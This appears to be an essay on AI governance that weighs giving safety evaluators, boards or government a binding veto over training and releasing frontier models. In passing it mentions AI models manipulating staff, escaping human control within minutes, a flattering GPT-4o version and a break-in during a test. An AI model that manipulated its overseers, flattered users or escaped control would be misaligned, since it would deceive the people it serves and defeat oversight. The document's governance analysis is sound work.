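The biggest difference between FDA reviewers and evaluators at AI companies is legal. A drug company cannot fire an FDA reviewer or sell the drug while it disputes her findings. The drug can't be sold until it is approved, so pressure on the reviewer affects when she approves it and how carefully she reviews it, but her refusal still counts. An evaluator at an AI company has no such legal backing, so a launch date set by her own employer may put more pressure on her than an equally long FDA deadline puts on a reviewer.

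## Arguments over giving specialists a binding veto

Some critics want AI companies to give evaluators or their leaders a veto as binding as an FDA reviewer's. Others would leave the final decision with executives, or give it to an independent board or the government.

### A veto for the people who know the model

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework left the final decision to the company's leaders. In the forum post *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, Akash praised much of the document but wanted the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of preparedness each to have a veto over development and deployment. Akash argued that if either of them saw an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, that would be a good reason to stop, even if the chief executive thought the model was safe.

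In *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that risky releases should need approval from the preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board, and that any one of them should be able to halt work immediately in an emergency. He thought such vetoes would have prevented the Challenger launch, which the engineers could only advise against. That depends on who would have held the veto. Thiokol's head of engineering gave way to his own company's managers the evening before the launch, and he might have done so even with a veto.

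The case for a veto is that evaluators usually know the most about how a model fails, and their success depends less on its sales than an executive's does. But a commenter on Akash's post pointed out that a veto changes who gets the job. Executives who tolerate a stubborn adviser may not want to appoint someone equally stubborn who can stop a launch. A cautious expert who can only persuade them may therefore do more good than an accommodating one who has a veto but sees no reason to use it.

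Suppose an outspoken expert without a veto notices 80% of dangerous models and persuades the executives to stop 60% of those. She stops 48% of all dangerous models. An accommodating colleague who notices only 40% stops at most 40%, even with a veto. He would stop more than her only if the executives accepted fewer than half of her warnings.

However, executives already choose their advisers. OpenAI's advisory group has had one-year terms since the original framework, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, and an adviser who wants another term has a reason to be agreeable even without a veto. A company could reduce this problem by letting its board appoint the veto holder for a single fixed term. If the outspoken expert in the example held the veto, she would stop 80% of dangerous models, so the method of appointment matters at least as much as the veto.

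### Advice to leaders who answer for the result

In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, the final decision stays with the company's leaders.

One argument against a binding veto draws on a 1983 distinction by the National Research Council, which advises the American government, between assessing a risk and managing it. Assessment describes the danger as accurately as possible, while management involves value judgements about what to give up to reduce it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that mixing the two can distort people's view of the risk. An evaluator can measure how much a model helps a novice to make a pathogen, but she cannot determine from her expertise alone how much medical progress would justify that help. If she also held a veto, she might adjust her estimates to fit the decision she wanted.

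Delay can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A specialist whose job is to prevent disasters may give too little weight to patients who would benefit from an earlier release. She may also know little about contracts, competitors or the law.

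Executives do not weigh everyone's gains and losses equally. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion, be worth another $500 million to its users and carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing the public $200 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the release does more harm than good on average. But if the company would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $200 million, and the release looks very profitable.

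Defenders of executive control can answer that the law should make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Amodei, for example, wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. But liability works best for damage that a company can afford, and gives much less protection against a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The case for leaving the decision to executives is weakest for such risks.

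### A board that decides on specialists' reports

An independent board could separate the deployment decision from both the people who test the model and the people who sell it. For internal deployment, Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff, which would evaluate the model, restrict access to it and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether employees could use the model, which ones, and for what purposes. Stix and colleagues would prefer outside experts on the board, because employees have more conflicts of interest. They suggest government officials could take over this role once models affect national security.

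Schuett, Reuel and Carlier compare the power of internal and external boards in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). Members of an internal board can get information more easily, but managers can disband the board. An external board can bind the company through a contract, although nobody can force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract. The only binding board that Schuett and colleagues found was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a trust, so an unpopular ruling does not immediately threaten the board's budget. Schuett and colleagues recommend that companies should not be able to remove board members for their decisions.

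Other boards have failed quickly or been ignored. Google shut down an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the ethics board's eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

A board also relies mainly on the company for information. Managers can withhold information or bury it in long documents, and a part-time board may not notice. Axon's board held only two official meetings a year. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that others may be able to disband or overrule a board, and cite OpenAI's former directors as an example.

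Hastings-Woodhouse offers a partial answer in her design for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Congress would give a board its powers by law, and the board would judge only technical safety, leaving diplomacy and strategy to others. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. A supermajority would have to approve each major step, such as starting to train a model, using it internally or giving it access to more systems. If approval took six votes out of nine, any four members could block a step. A private company could copy much of this design, but it could not give the board the same legal protection.

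A board may be too slow in an emergency, so Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The employee would contact a designated senior colleague, who would have to carry out the instruction. This colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. If the threat was credible, the board and a senior government official would hear about it within several more hours. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision.

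An employee could abuse the right to halt the project in order to sabotage it, but a time limit on each halt limits the delay. Suppose 500 people have the right, and each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year. The project can then expect ten false alarms a year, which would stop work for ten hours in total if each halt lasted an hour, or ten weeks if each lasted a week. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request a halt, which would make sabotage harder but might be too slow if a model could escape human control within minutes.

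OpenAI's Control Room lets researchers stop a job quickly. It is harder for an AI company to decide who may restart a job, because a short halt achieves little if the head of research can lift it without addressing the concern that prompted it.

### The last word outside the company

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would take some decisions away from companies like his. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but would have to follow a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

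Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, with narrow exceptions such as safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. An agency could extend the wait and would set capability thresholds above which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggests no figures for these thresholds.

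This plan would not give in-house specialists a veto, but an evaluator whose manager ignored her could point an embedded colleague to the evidence, and that colleague would not need the company's permission to take it seriously.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) makes the narrower proposal that companies develop models freely but face outside checks before a wide release, as drug companies do. This would interfere less with research but would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

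Critics of Amodei's plan fear that the companies would end up controlling their regulator. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that the likely evaluators are too close to Anthropic. It reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Such ties would be a good reason for an agency to choose and pay the evaluators itself, though they do not prove that anyone's findings are biased.

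Regulation can also favour large companies without corruption. Testing and paperwork that cost $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic (2026) tried to avoid this in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework's rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt most start-ups, but not a well-funded newcomer with no sales yet.

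The economist Alex Tabarrok has a different answer to the charge of capture. According to UA.News, he argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress gives some support to both sides. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by thezvi, thought it set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. A legal power to block would do little if the government first had to prove that a model would cause a disaster. But Calvin could criticise the draft because it had leaked, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it.

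Other critics find the plan too weak. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any rule for risk reports could stop a reluctant company from gaming it. He adds that embedded evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce capability thresholds until there are reliable ways to measure capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

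Congress may soon have to decide this issue. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders want to act, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be unreceptive.

### Whether specialists are independent

People who trust evaluators more than executives tend to favour a veto, but evaluators also depend on the company, which pays their salaries, often gives them shares and decides whether to promote them. The letter that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 showed that staff can have a large financial interest in their company's success. Outsiders have less at stake but usually know less. A company can let them learn more by giving them desks and passes for years, but this may also make them more sympathetic to its aims.

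Records of appointments and objections would help show how serious a problem it is if companies give the veto to people who are unlikely to object. A company could record how often its head of evaluations objected before and after the post gained a veto, and whether people who objected kept their jobs. If objections became rarer while outside testers found as many faults as before, the company probably chose someone more accommodating. The comparison should include informal objections, because a veto holder may get a model changed without using the veto.

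### How often they are right

A veto is more attractive if specialists can tell dangerous models from safe ones, and their ability to do so depends partly on whom the company counts as a specialist. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the ideas saw the danger very differently from those who didn't. Two companies could therefore appoint equally distinguished experts and get opposite verdicts on the same model.

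Earlier disputes provide examples for both sides. The testers who disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o were right. In 2006, NASA's safety chief and chief engineer voted against a shuttle launch, but the shuttle flew and returned safely. Neither case is much evidence of how often specialists are right in general.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team estimate the probability of a catastrophe before each major step, though she concedes that nobody has a well-established method for this. Companies could begin by estimating the chance of more common faults and checking the results. If specialists gave each of 50 releases a 10% chance of a serious fault, about five should turn out to have one. If twelve did, that would suggest the specialists had underestimated the risk, and if none did, that they had overestimated it. They would have to write down their estimates before release,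 including those for models they approved, so that nobody could later count only the warnings that came true.

When a specialist blocks a model, customers never use it, so the company can't directly observe whether blocking it was a mistake. The company could still learn something if it later released the model with few changes, or if a rival released a similar one. These comparisons would be rough, but without them a specialist who blocked every model would appear never to have made a mistake.

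### Who pays for waiting

Specialists with a binding veto may block too many good models, because they usually bear little of the resulting loss. Executives may likewise release too many bad models, because they may bear little of the harm. How much a company loses by holding a model back is also uncertain. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", but it also quotes a skeptic who suspected that the company had simply missed its schedule and presented the delay as a virtue.

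Delay is more useful if people use the time well. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. For each hold, a company could record the planned date, the cost, the work done during the delay and any faults staff found. If nine holds out of ten produced neither new evidence nor a better safeguard, the company should probably make its vetoes shorter or harder to use. It should allow more time for tests before setting a launch date if staff often found serious faults in the extra weeks.

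### What happens if rivals go ahead

The value of one company's veto depends on where the danger comes from. If a model might escape from the company's computers, deciding not to train or run it removes that danger, whatever competitors do. If the danger is that criminals will use any capable model to design a weapon, a veto achieves little once a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

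Amodei hopes that careful companies will lead others to be more careful. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators, which fits his account. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei had called for a slower pace and the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea.

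A national law would bind American rivals but not Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed each new American model by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because staff could continue their research with older models.

The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. This pattern ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, rather than when it runs short of chips. If that is right, a specialist's reasons for blocking a model may matter more than the block. Sharing those reasons could persuade competitors that they face the same danger, and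 without them competitors would have no cause to stop.

To test this, researchers would need the date and published reasons for each hold, and a record of what competitors did in the following months. They would also need to know about models that competitors used only internally. Only people with access to the companies could supply this information, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one running existing models for customers.
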